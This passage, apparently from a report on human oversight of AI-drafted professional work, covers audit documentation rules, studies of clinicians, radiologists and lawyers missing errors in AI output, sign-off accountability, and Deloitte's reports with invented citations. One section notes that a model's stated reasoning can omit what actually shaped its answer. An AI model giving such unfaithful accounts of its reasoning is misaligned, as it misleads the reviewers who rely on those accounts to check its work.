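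This is correct for a reviewer, human or AI, who has only the draft. But it doesn't hold for every check short of a full redo.

Some omissions do leave a trace. If the valuation memo lists rents that add up to $2.1 million but gives the total as $2.4 million, a tenant may be missing. The firm can create such traces deliberately with a completeness list, which sets out what every draft of a certain kind must cover. If the firm's template for lease memos has an entry for notices received from tenants, the model has to fill it in or leave a visible blank. If it writes "none", the reviewer can check that statement against the correspondence.

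A completeness checklist covers only matters that someone anticipated. No general template would include a neighbor's plan to build a tower that blocks the light. A checklist that a model wrote may also have the same gaps as the draft.

Auditors have another partial check, which depends on the direction of the test. They trace sales from the accounts to the delivery notes to find out whether recorded sales are real, and from the delivery notes to the accounts to find out whether any are missing. As with the board minutes, the citations in an AI draft help only with the first test. To find omissions, a reviewer can pick 25 important passages from the leases and look for each one in the memo. This takes far less time than writing a new memo, and if three of the passages are missing, the reviewer knows the draft needs much more work.

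A similar check works in law when the missing item is in a searchable collection. A lawyer can look up which cases cite the statute at issue and see whether the brief deals with the binding ones. This check won't catch the omission of a fact that the client mentioned on the phone.

Redoing the work isn't always enough either. Someone who revalued the office building from the same leases and sales would also have missed the largest tenant's letter.

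Williams contrasts AI drafting with the software that lawyers use to find relevant documents before a trial. That software searches a finite set of documents, so lawyers can estimate its recall, the share of relevant documents it found. A generated brief has no comparable set to measure against, and Williams infers that statistical methods do not apply to it. That is mostly right about a single brief, but a firm can still run its system on 200 old leases with known guarantees and count how many guarantees the resulting memos leave out. Williams's own research agenda calls for error rates by task.

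One part of the IAASB proposal could make omissions from a risk assessment more harmful. ISA 330 requires auditors to perform substantive procedures on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low they assess the risk. The board proposes to drop this requirement and rely more on risk assessment, balanced by stronger rules on documentation and on stepping back to evaluate the evidence. Staff at the AUASB warned that risk assessments may not be perfect, and noted that American standards would still require testing of material items even where the risk is low. If an AI system drafts the risk assessment and leaves out a risk, someone still tests the balance under the current rule, but perhaps nobody would under the proposal.

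### Can a model's reasoning go in the audit file?

Many AI systems produce a written account of how they reached an answer, and it can look much like an audit working paper. Under ISA 230, the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and the significant judgments behind its conclusions. AS 1215 sets a similar test for American audits. An experienced auditor could probably follow a model's reasoning easily.

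A model's stated reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, so it may not be a true account of how the model reached that answer. A file that relies on this reasoning might give a clear, orderly description of a procedure that did not happen that way.

A model's reasoning should have about the same status that ISA 230 gives an auditor's oral explanation, which is not adequate support for the work on its own but may explain or clarify what is in the file. The FRC suggests displaying the reasoning, with references to the information considered, to help prevent auditors from misinterpreting an output. This is a good use of it because the auditor can open the documents it refers to.

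Even a completely faithful account of the model's reasoning would leave the audit file incomplete, because the file has to document the auditor's judgments. The account would explain why the model chose a yield of 6.5%, but not why the partner accepted it.

For an AI-drafted memo, a useful file would contain the prompt, the model version, the documents supplied, the passages a person checked, what that person found, and why the team accepted the conclusion. ISA 230 requires the identifying characteristics of the items tested, such as contract numbers, so that someone else can repeat the test on the same contracts. In the FRC's contract example, the audit file records why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, their risk indicators, and the testing that followed. The firm keeps its other documentation on the tool centrally.

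Firms will have to work out most of these details themselves. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material* on documentation covers AI applications, but it doesn't change the standards, and it still refers to the quality control standard that ISQM 1 has replaced. The August proposal would add no documentation requirements to ISA 500.

### Output that anyone can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes verify AI output without trusting the model. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that OpenAI posted the work of an unreleased model on October 6 and withdrew the three preprints over a sign error. According to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the papers came with proof code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the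 ones before. A reader who runs the code doesn't need to know how the model found the proof or whether its stated reasoning was honest.

A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, including a sign error that a human reader can easily miss. The contrast with professional work is sharpest for omissions. A proof that lacks a necessary step fails, because the theorem determines exactly what the proof has to establish. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove, since a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass.

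Programs can check parts of a professional draft in a similar way. They can confirm that a quoted clause appears word for word in the lease, that the rents add up to the stated total, and that a cited case exists. Firms should run these checks on every draft because they take little effort and don't depend on a reviewer's attention. But the checks have the same limit as the proof code. A quotation can match the lease exactly even though a later amendment replaced the clause. And no program can confirm that a valuation memo contains everything it should, because nobody has listed in advance everything that might affect a building's value.

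## How often do professionals miss errors in AI output?

Professionals miss a large share of the errors in AI output, even when they have what they need to find them. In the experiments that most resemble signing an AI draft, reviewers missed between 40% and 75% of the errors. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and the rate depends heavily on the task. People do much better when they have a precise question to answer and can check the answer quickly.

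Some researchers plant errors in finished drafts and count how many reviewers find. Others give people a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, and measure how often people follow it when it is wrong. Both kinds of study are relevant to a professional who signs an AI-drafted memo, who could miss a factual error or accept a wrong conclusion.

### Checking a draft with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to edit and send AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error:

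- a misspelled medication name;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no sense of urgency about signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of 20 physicians missed each of four errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Only one physician caught all four, and five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

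All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. A busy doctor might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without an AI draft, but 13 of 20 physicians would be very unlikely to misspell the same drug independently.

Other studies report higher detection rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures on how well people detect omissions in medical documents. One figure comes from *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that flags errors in medical summaries. Another comes from Shen and colleagues (2026), who tested radiologists on missing words that can be inferred from the rest of the report.

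| Study | Who reviewed | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Serious errors in replies to patients | About 25–35% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions in summaries | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words | 62% on average (range 42–92%) |

The two higher figures probably overstate how well ordinary review catches errors. Fox and colleagues call the 50% an optimistic upper bound, and *CARE* describes its clinician study as preliminary. That study had three participants and used benchmark tasks. A missing word is also easier to notice than a missing fact, because the sentence no longer makes sense without it.

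Biro's physicians missed omissions about as often as they missed wrong statements, which seems to conflict with the idea that omissions are harder to catch. The comparison is weak because it rests on only four errors. The task may also have made omissions easier to catch, because the patient's message was short and the physicians had to read it anyway. Anyone who thought about the symptoms could see what the reply lacked. A lawyer checking a memo against 300 pages of leases doesn't have that advantage.

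### Errors in the notes that doctors sign

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and verified at least one failure in 31% of the 565 resulting notes. The figure falls to 25% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

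Omissions seem to be the most common problem. In three earlier audits by people, they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. A newer model shows the same pattern more sharply. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) examined 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found hallucinations in 2 and omissions in 25, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

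Doctors also leave things out of their notes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was between 7 and 11 per note, depending on the collection. Their standard is strict, since a good short note can properly omit some of what the patient said. Still, an AI draft with an omission may be as complete as the note it replaces.

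The number of errors a reviewer misses depends partly on who decides what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues describe a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Probably the clinicians overlooked many errors and the software also flagged things that no doctor would care about. In another study, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on which of an automated reviewer's flags were genuine errors.

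*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis who tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, although that was not the treatment plan.

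Those percentages include only the errors the physicians noticed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, and the true error rates may be higher. The physicians had also agreed to look for errors in these notes. As a rough illustration, 1,000 such drafts would include 53 with a serious error. At the detection rates in Biro's experiment, 34 to 40 of those drafts would still be wrong after review. At the radiologists' average rate, about 20 would.

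The scribe's vendor also measured editing. Physicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. They may have checked the unedited notes and found nothing to correct, since they had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The variation between physicians is more worrying, since one changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Differences in specialty and style explain some of that, but the physicians probably weren't all reviewing equally carefully.

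Self-reports suggest that many drafts escape close review. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital in early 2026. The 56 who used AI for documentation at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line, and 64% of them said they had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. People seldom understate how careful they are, so the true share checked is probably lower. If reviewers checked 70% of drafts and found 60% of the errors in those, for example, they would catch 42% of all errors, unless the drafts they skipped had fewer errors than the ones they checked.

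Experience with AI-drafted patient messages looks rather different from Biro's simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots between 2023 and 2025, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they did use. These clinicians were not accepting drafts blindly, but they could still have missed errors, because a doctor can shorten a message and warm up its tone without noticing that the advice is out of date.

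### Following advice that is wrong

The best-known evidence on AI advice from before language models were common comes from radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, a supposed AI system suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious the image looked. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

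| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap may come from the right ones helping. The "AI" was simulated and was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use.

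A smaller experiment in the same review is more relevant to omissions. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers could see the whole image both times. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them, much as a memo that mentions no problem with a tenant may reassure a partner. The researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary screening.

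Professionals also defer to wrong advice when it comes from people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust confident advice too readily, which presumably also affects a partner reading a junior's memo.

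Language models produce similar effects. In one randomized trial, 44 physicians could consult a model's suggestions while working through six cases. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. All the physicians had already completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Sánchez points out that the trial shows this training was not enough, but can't show that it was useless, because there was no untrained group.

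*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy to significantly below what the professionals achieved without AI.

The rate at which people agree with wrong advice can mislead unless researchers also measure what people would have done alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them only in consultations chosen at random. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched them in 55.8% of cases where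 the doctor could see them and 38.8% where the doctor could not.

So more than two-thirds of the apparent copying might have happened anyway, because difficult cases lead doctors and models to the same errors. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with AI. The system used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. I would discount the benefit somewhat because the system's vendor employs one of the paper's authors and the doctors without AI had no reference works to consult, but the method is still worth copying.

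Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those with access were about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that they expected the model to get wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

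That last task is probably the closest of these experiments to an AI-drafted professional memo. The consultants had the interview notes, and most could evidently have reached the right answer, but the model's plausible, well-written answer led some of them away from evidence they already had. The audit manager who has the tenant's letter in another part of the file is in a similar position.

Some errors can't be seen in any single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Each recommendation named a plausible candidate or borrower, and the discrimination showed only across many decisions, so even a conscientious overseer who sees files one at a time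 has little chance of noticing it.

Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it. Sánchez recounts that a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it had seen many false alerts, but no individual doctor could work out the rate.

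### Ignoring advice that is right

Professionals also reject AI advice that they should accept. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex accounting estimate. The evidence came from the audit firm's AI system for some auditors and from a human specialist for others. The AI group proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure, especially when the client had based its estimate on fairly objective inputs.

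An auditor who discounts sound evidence from an AI lets the client's misstatement stand. This mistake is the opposite of automation bias, but it also leaves the accounts wrong. The usual advice to be more skeptical of AI can make it more likely, because an auditor who distrusts the system on principle will sometimes side with the client's managers, who have their own reasons for preferring a particular number.

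The auditors in Commerford's study were judging a specialized system, before most of them could have used a language model at work. Trials of language models suggest that the problem persists. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better by adopting its answers, so they must have asked it poor questions or rejected good answers. The trial did not test which of these happened. Cusacovich and colleagues note that a later trial, which built GPT-4 into the workflow, found a modest improvement.

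Under-reliance is easier to miss than over-reliance, since nobody reports an incident when a professional overrules a correct draft and writes something slightly worse. A firm that tests only whether reviewers catch planted errors would not detect it, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Two studies with better results

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal task in which AI made people faster and more accurate. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt-collection case against more than a dozen requirements. Nobody argues the debtor's side, so this review is the debtor's main protection.

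The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Half worked alone, and the others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the filings that they could open in the original document. Students with AI were correct about 5 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

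Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because students working alone rejected many valid claims. But students with AI also found more of the real defects. The researchers' figures for the individual requirements imply that they found 75 of 89 defects (84%), while students working alone found 67 (75%). Students with AI caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right, but the correct recommendations they accepted more than made up for this.

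The students seem to have trusted the AI too little on one requirement, that the plaintiff not ask for more than the original complaint allowed. The AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for students working alone and 91% for students with AI.

The gap between the 84% and Biro's 25–35% is not evidence that law students review better than doctors, because the tasks differed. The students knew they were there to find defects and had a checklist of exactly what could be wrong. Biro's physicians had to notice errors without prompting, in a message they mostly wanted to send. The legal task also confined everything relevant to about 55 pages of filings, while much of the difficulty in a valuation memo or a legal opinion lies in knowing which questions to ask.

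The other encouraging study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), took place in two busy hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot alone than for those who had not used it, and doctors rated the reports as far more useful than the bare details they otherwise received.

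The researchers worried that doctors would copy the chatbot's assessment, so they tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. The classifier performed close to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

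This is good evidence, from real patients, that the chatbot didn't change the doctors' notes wholesale. It is weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a wrong diagnosis. The researchers planted no errors, and the doctors' notes explicitly disagreed with the reports in only 3–6% of cases, though many notes didn't address the point. If the chatbot and the doctor usually agree, copying is hard to detect. The doctors also spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, so some may not have absorbed enough to be misled. But 65% said the chatbot was useful in their decisions, and most of those valued its diagnostic suggestions.

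### What makes errors easier to catch

How easy the output is to check probably explains more of the variation between these studies than any other factor. A law student could confirm the date of a last payment by opening the cited page. The largest gains, with the AI cutting errors by up to 62%, came on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for one fact. Checking a model's open-ended diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one, which is how Sánchez interprets the disappointing result of the GPT-4 trial. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

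The form of the output also affects how often professionals miss errors. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students who read legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Readers have to look at the source to use highlights, but they can skip it when they have a summary. Fluent explanations of an answer can lead readers to miss more errors, because they tend to increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

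Expertise helps, but less than professionals might hope. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. This is awkward for firms, which tend to give the first review of a draft to a junior. But expertise only helps reviewers who apply it. Biro's physicians were all qualified to recognize ketoacidosis, and 15 of the 20 missed it.

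The evidence on time pressure is weaker than people often assume. None of these experiments assigned reviewers to different time limits, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra five minutes. Biro and colleagues suggest that fatigue and workload were among the reasons their physicians missed errors, which is plausible but untested. In the default-judgment study, students working alone were much more willing to reject claims than the court had been. In one sample, the court had granted all 92 requested judgments, although the researchers found major defects in six of the cases. The students had more time per case than court staff, but they also had a checklist and no backlog, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone.

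Trust seems to reduce checking. In the Romanian survey, people who trusted AI output more verified less of it, though the relationship was only moderate and a survey can't show which came first. Perhaps people who trust it more use it for easier documents.

### Do these results still hold in late 2026?

The findings about people are probably less dated than the findings about AI. Dratsch's radiologists responded to a system that didn't exist, and other physicians did no better when the wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert, so those results don't depend on the model. A better model will give wrong advice less often, but there is no obvious reason why people would be better at resisting the wrong advice it still gives.

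Error rates in the experiments were probably higher than in practice. Biro planted serious errors in 22% of the drafts, Dratsch made 30% of the later suggestions incorrect, and the trial of trained physicians introduced errors into half the cases. Reviewers tend to be less watchful when errors are rare, so they may catch a smaller share in practice. But a doctor answering a real patient has more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a simulation.

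Planted errors also tend to be cleaner than natural ones. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from realistic clinical notes, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Real omissions are often partial. A note might leave an examination finding out of the section where the next doctor will look for it, but still allude to it in the conclusion. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch partial omissions.

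The mix of errors has also changed. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or models of similar age, or imitated even older systems. If newer models rarely invent facts but still leave things out, as Gemini's summaries suggest, today's reviewers may find a smaller share of the errors than reviewers did in these experiments.

A firm that has not measured its own reviewers would be optimistic to assume that they find more than about half of the serious errors in an open-ended draft. If they read the draft quickly and without its sources, a third is a safer guess. For a closed checklist with a citation for every answer, 80% is realistic, provided the checklist covers what could go wrong.

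## Does a sign-off requirement produce real scrutiny?

A sign-off requirement produces some scrutiny, mainly for errors the signer expects someone else to find later. It gives signers much less reason to look for errors that would probably never come to light. A signature alone is weak evidence that anyone examined the work.

Most reviewers in the experiments on missed errors lost nothing when they missed one. A professional who signs a deliverable can lose money, a client or a license, so their review might be better. The evidence on how much better comes from audits, court cases and laboratory experiments, and much of it concerns work people prepared without AI.

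### What the signature attests

In the United States, the audit firm signs the audit report, and the engagement partner is responsible for the work behind it. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, requires due professional care, which concerns "what the auditor does and how well the auditor does it". For the partner, this includes assigning and supervising the work properly. An experienced auditor from outside the team then evaluates the team's significant judgments and conclusions in an engagement quality review. CFO Dive notes that a firm may not issue an audit report without this review.

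Part 161 of the New York courts' rules includes a model rule for filings prepared with AI, which judges have been able to adopt since June 1, 2026. As quoted by Williams, the rule requires whoever files a document to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. The signature certifies that this review took place. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), an ethics opinion, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

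Engineering has a stricter rule. American engineers may generally put their seal only on work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing documents after someone else has finished them does not qualify as responsible charge.

A lawyer who reads an AI-drafted brief closely and checks every authority can sign it under Part 161, but an engineer who took no part in choosing the loads and materials could not seal an AI-drafted design, however closely they read it. The engineering rule probably deals better with omissions, because someone who helped decide what the work should cover is more likely to notice what is missing. It also uses up some of the time the AI saved.

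### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The government has since released letters about what went wrong, which give an unusually clear view of how a large firm checked AI output.

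Deloitte described its use of AI in a September 2, 2025 letter to the Department of Finance. With the client's consent, the team had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. Shortly before delivering the report, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own system, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks". One was to shorten a summary of a court case. The other was to complete and format the citations, using drafts and a full list of sources that the team supplied.

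Everyone on the team had AI training that covered the importance of checking output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that its staff reviewed the output and that this review "corrected some errors" but did not identify all of them.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found errors that the review had missed. As Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, and knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of it. A journalist then sent the department a list of four suspect sources. Two were books wrongly attributed to Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. The others were an article that did not appear to exist and a real article under the wrong title. The report also contained an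 invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

Finding these errors required little judgment. A library catalog search would have exposed the false book references, and the court judgment was public. The tasks looked clerical, which may be why the reviewers did not check the results more carefully.

Deloitte assured the Department of Finance that the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew "the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, rejected this in a letter of September 8. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologized immediately and blamed poorly transcribed references, but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement in writing. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded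 the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11.

Deloitte agreed to refund that payment, which was a little over a fifth of the fee. On September 26, after a review directed by its chief risk officer, it sent a corrected report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The new version disclosed the use of AI, but the disclosure Deloitte described in its covering letter was about the code-analysis tool, which the client had approved, rather than the tools that produced the false citations.

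Deloitte was evidently able to find errors in the report, since it found more when it reviewed the report again after the journalist's query. By then it knew that the report contained errors and that outsiders were looking for more. This fits the idea that accountability improves checking when discovery seems likely, although checking is also easier for a reviewer who knows that errors are present.

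A similar case followed in Canada. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health care report for Newfoundland and Labrador that cost nearly C$1.6 million and cited papers that do not exist. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. Outsiders again found the errors, about six months after the province released the report.

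### How often signed audits fall short

Sign-off often failed to ensure good work long before AI was used for drafting. The PCAOB inspects a selection of completed audits every year. Its most serious type of finding, listed in Part I.A of the inspection report, is that the firm issued its audit opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. In each audit with such a finding, a partner had taken responsibility for the opinion, and a quality reviewer should have approved it.

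Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | Inspected in 2023 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

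Smaller firms tend to do worse. In 2024, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected. It also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These percentages probably overstate the problem in a typical audit, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. A finding also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte's American firm. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That figure is reassuring, even though the center represents the audit industry and companies restate only errors that someone discovers.

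Every firm in the table had the same duties in every year, yet BDO's rate was nearly seven times Deloitte's in 2025, even after falling by more than half in two years. Since the duties were constant, these differences must come from other things, such as training, methods, staffing, the choice of audits and how strict the inspectors are. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and people.

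George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is skeptical of the latest results in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, while the earlier trend pointed to 14% to 17%. Kramer calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance of so large a drop from random variation alone. The government had recently replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. If he is right, the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how carefully partners now review their audits.

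Inspectors look at the work behind a signature, but a firm's own record of who approved what can be worthless as evidence of review. In 2024 the SEC, the American markets regulator, found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied workpapers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals by the partner, Benjamin Borgers, and a quality reviewer, neither of whom had reviewed the work. According to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*, one employee used several usernames to sign off all the workpapers within seconds. The firm and its owner paid $14 million, and the SEC barred both from practicing before it.

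This was fraud, so it is not a guide to how ordinary firms behave. But an honest reviewer who skims a long AI draft and approves it leaves much the same record as one who spent a day on it. The time between opening a document and approving it is a slightly better indicator of scrutiny than the approval itself. It can show that a review was too short, but not that it was thorough, since someone can leave a document open without reading it.

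### Does putting a partner's name on the audit help?

If personal accountability improves scrutiny, audits should get better when the public can see which partner was responsible. Two rule changes allowed researchers to test this.

British partners have signed audit reports in their own names since 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that after the rule took effect, British companies' accounts showed fewer signs of managed earnings and auditors issued more qualified opinions, which express a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or charged more for the personal risk. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious.

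Comparisons with other countries reduce that problem. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners already had to sign. After the change, the British companies gained a larger following among financial analysts relative to the others. This suggests that outsiders found the accounts more useful, but it is an indirect measure of how well anyone checked them.

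The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate public form, while the firm alone signs the report. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared affected companies with several control groups and found that any immediate effect was limited to particular measures of quality, control groups or types of company. They were "unable to detect a significant change in audit quality" from the rule (quoted in CFO Dive). Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher quality and higher fees in the first year. The results seem to depend on how researchers measure quality and which companies they compare, so the true effect is unlikely to be large.

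Greater accountability can also make people defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the American change, auditors more often warned that a company might not survive, and issued more false alarms about companies that did. Someone signing off on an AI draft might similarly add caveats instead of checking whether it is right.

All of these studies measure the effect of making a responsible partner more visible. The partner was already liable to discipline and lawsuits before the change, so the results don't show what would happen if nobody had to take responsibility, which would probably be much worse.

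### Invented citations in signed court filings

The best-known failures of sign-off with AI are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Lawyers who sign a filing in an American court generally certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, a duty that long predates ChatGPT. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported on November 23 that legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide.

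Many of the people who filed these documents were not lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 involved people representing themselves. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up most of the American legal profession, so this doesn't show that they are more careless than large firms.

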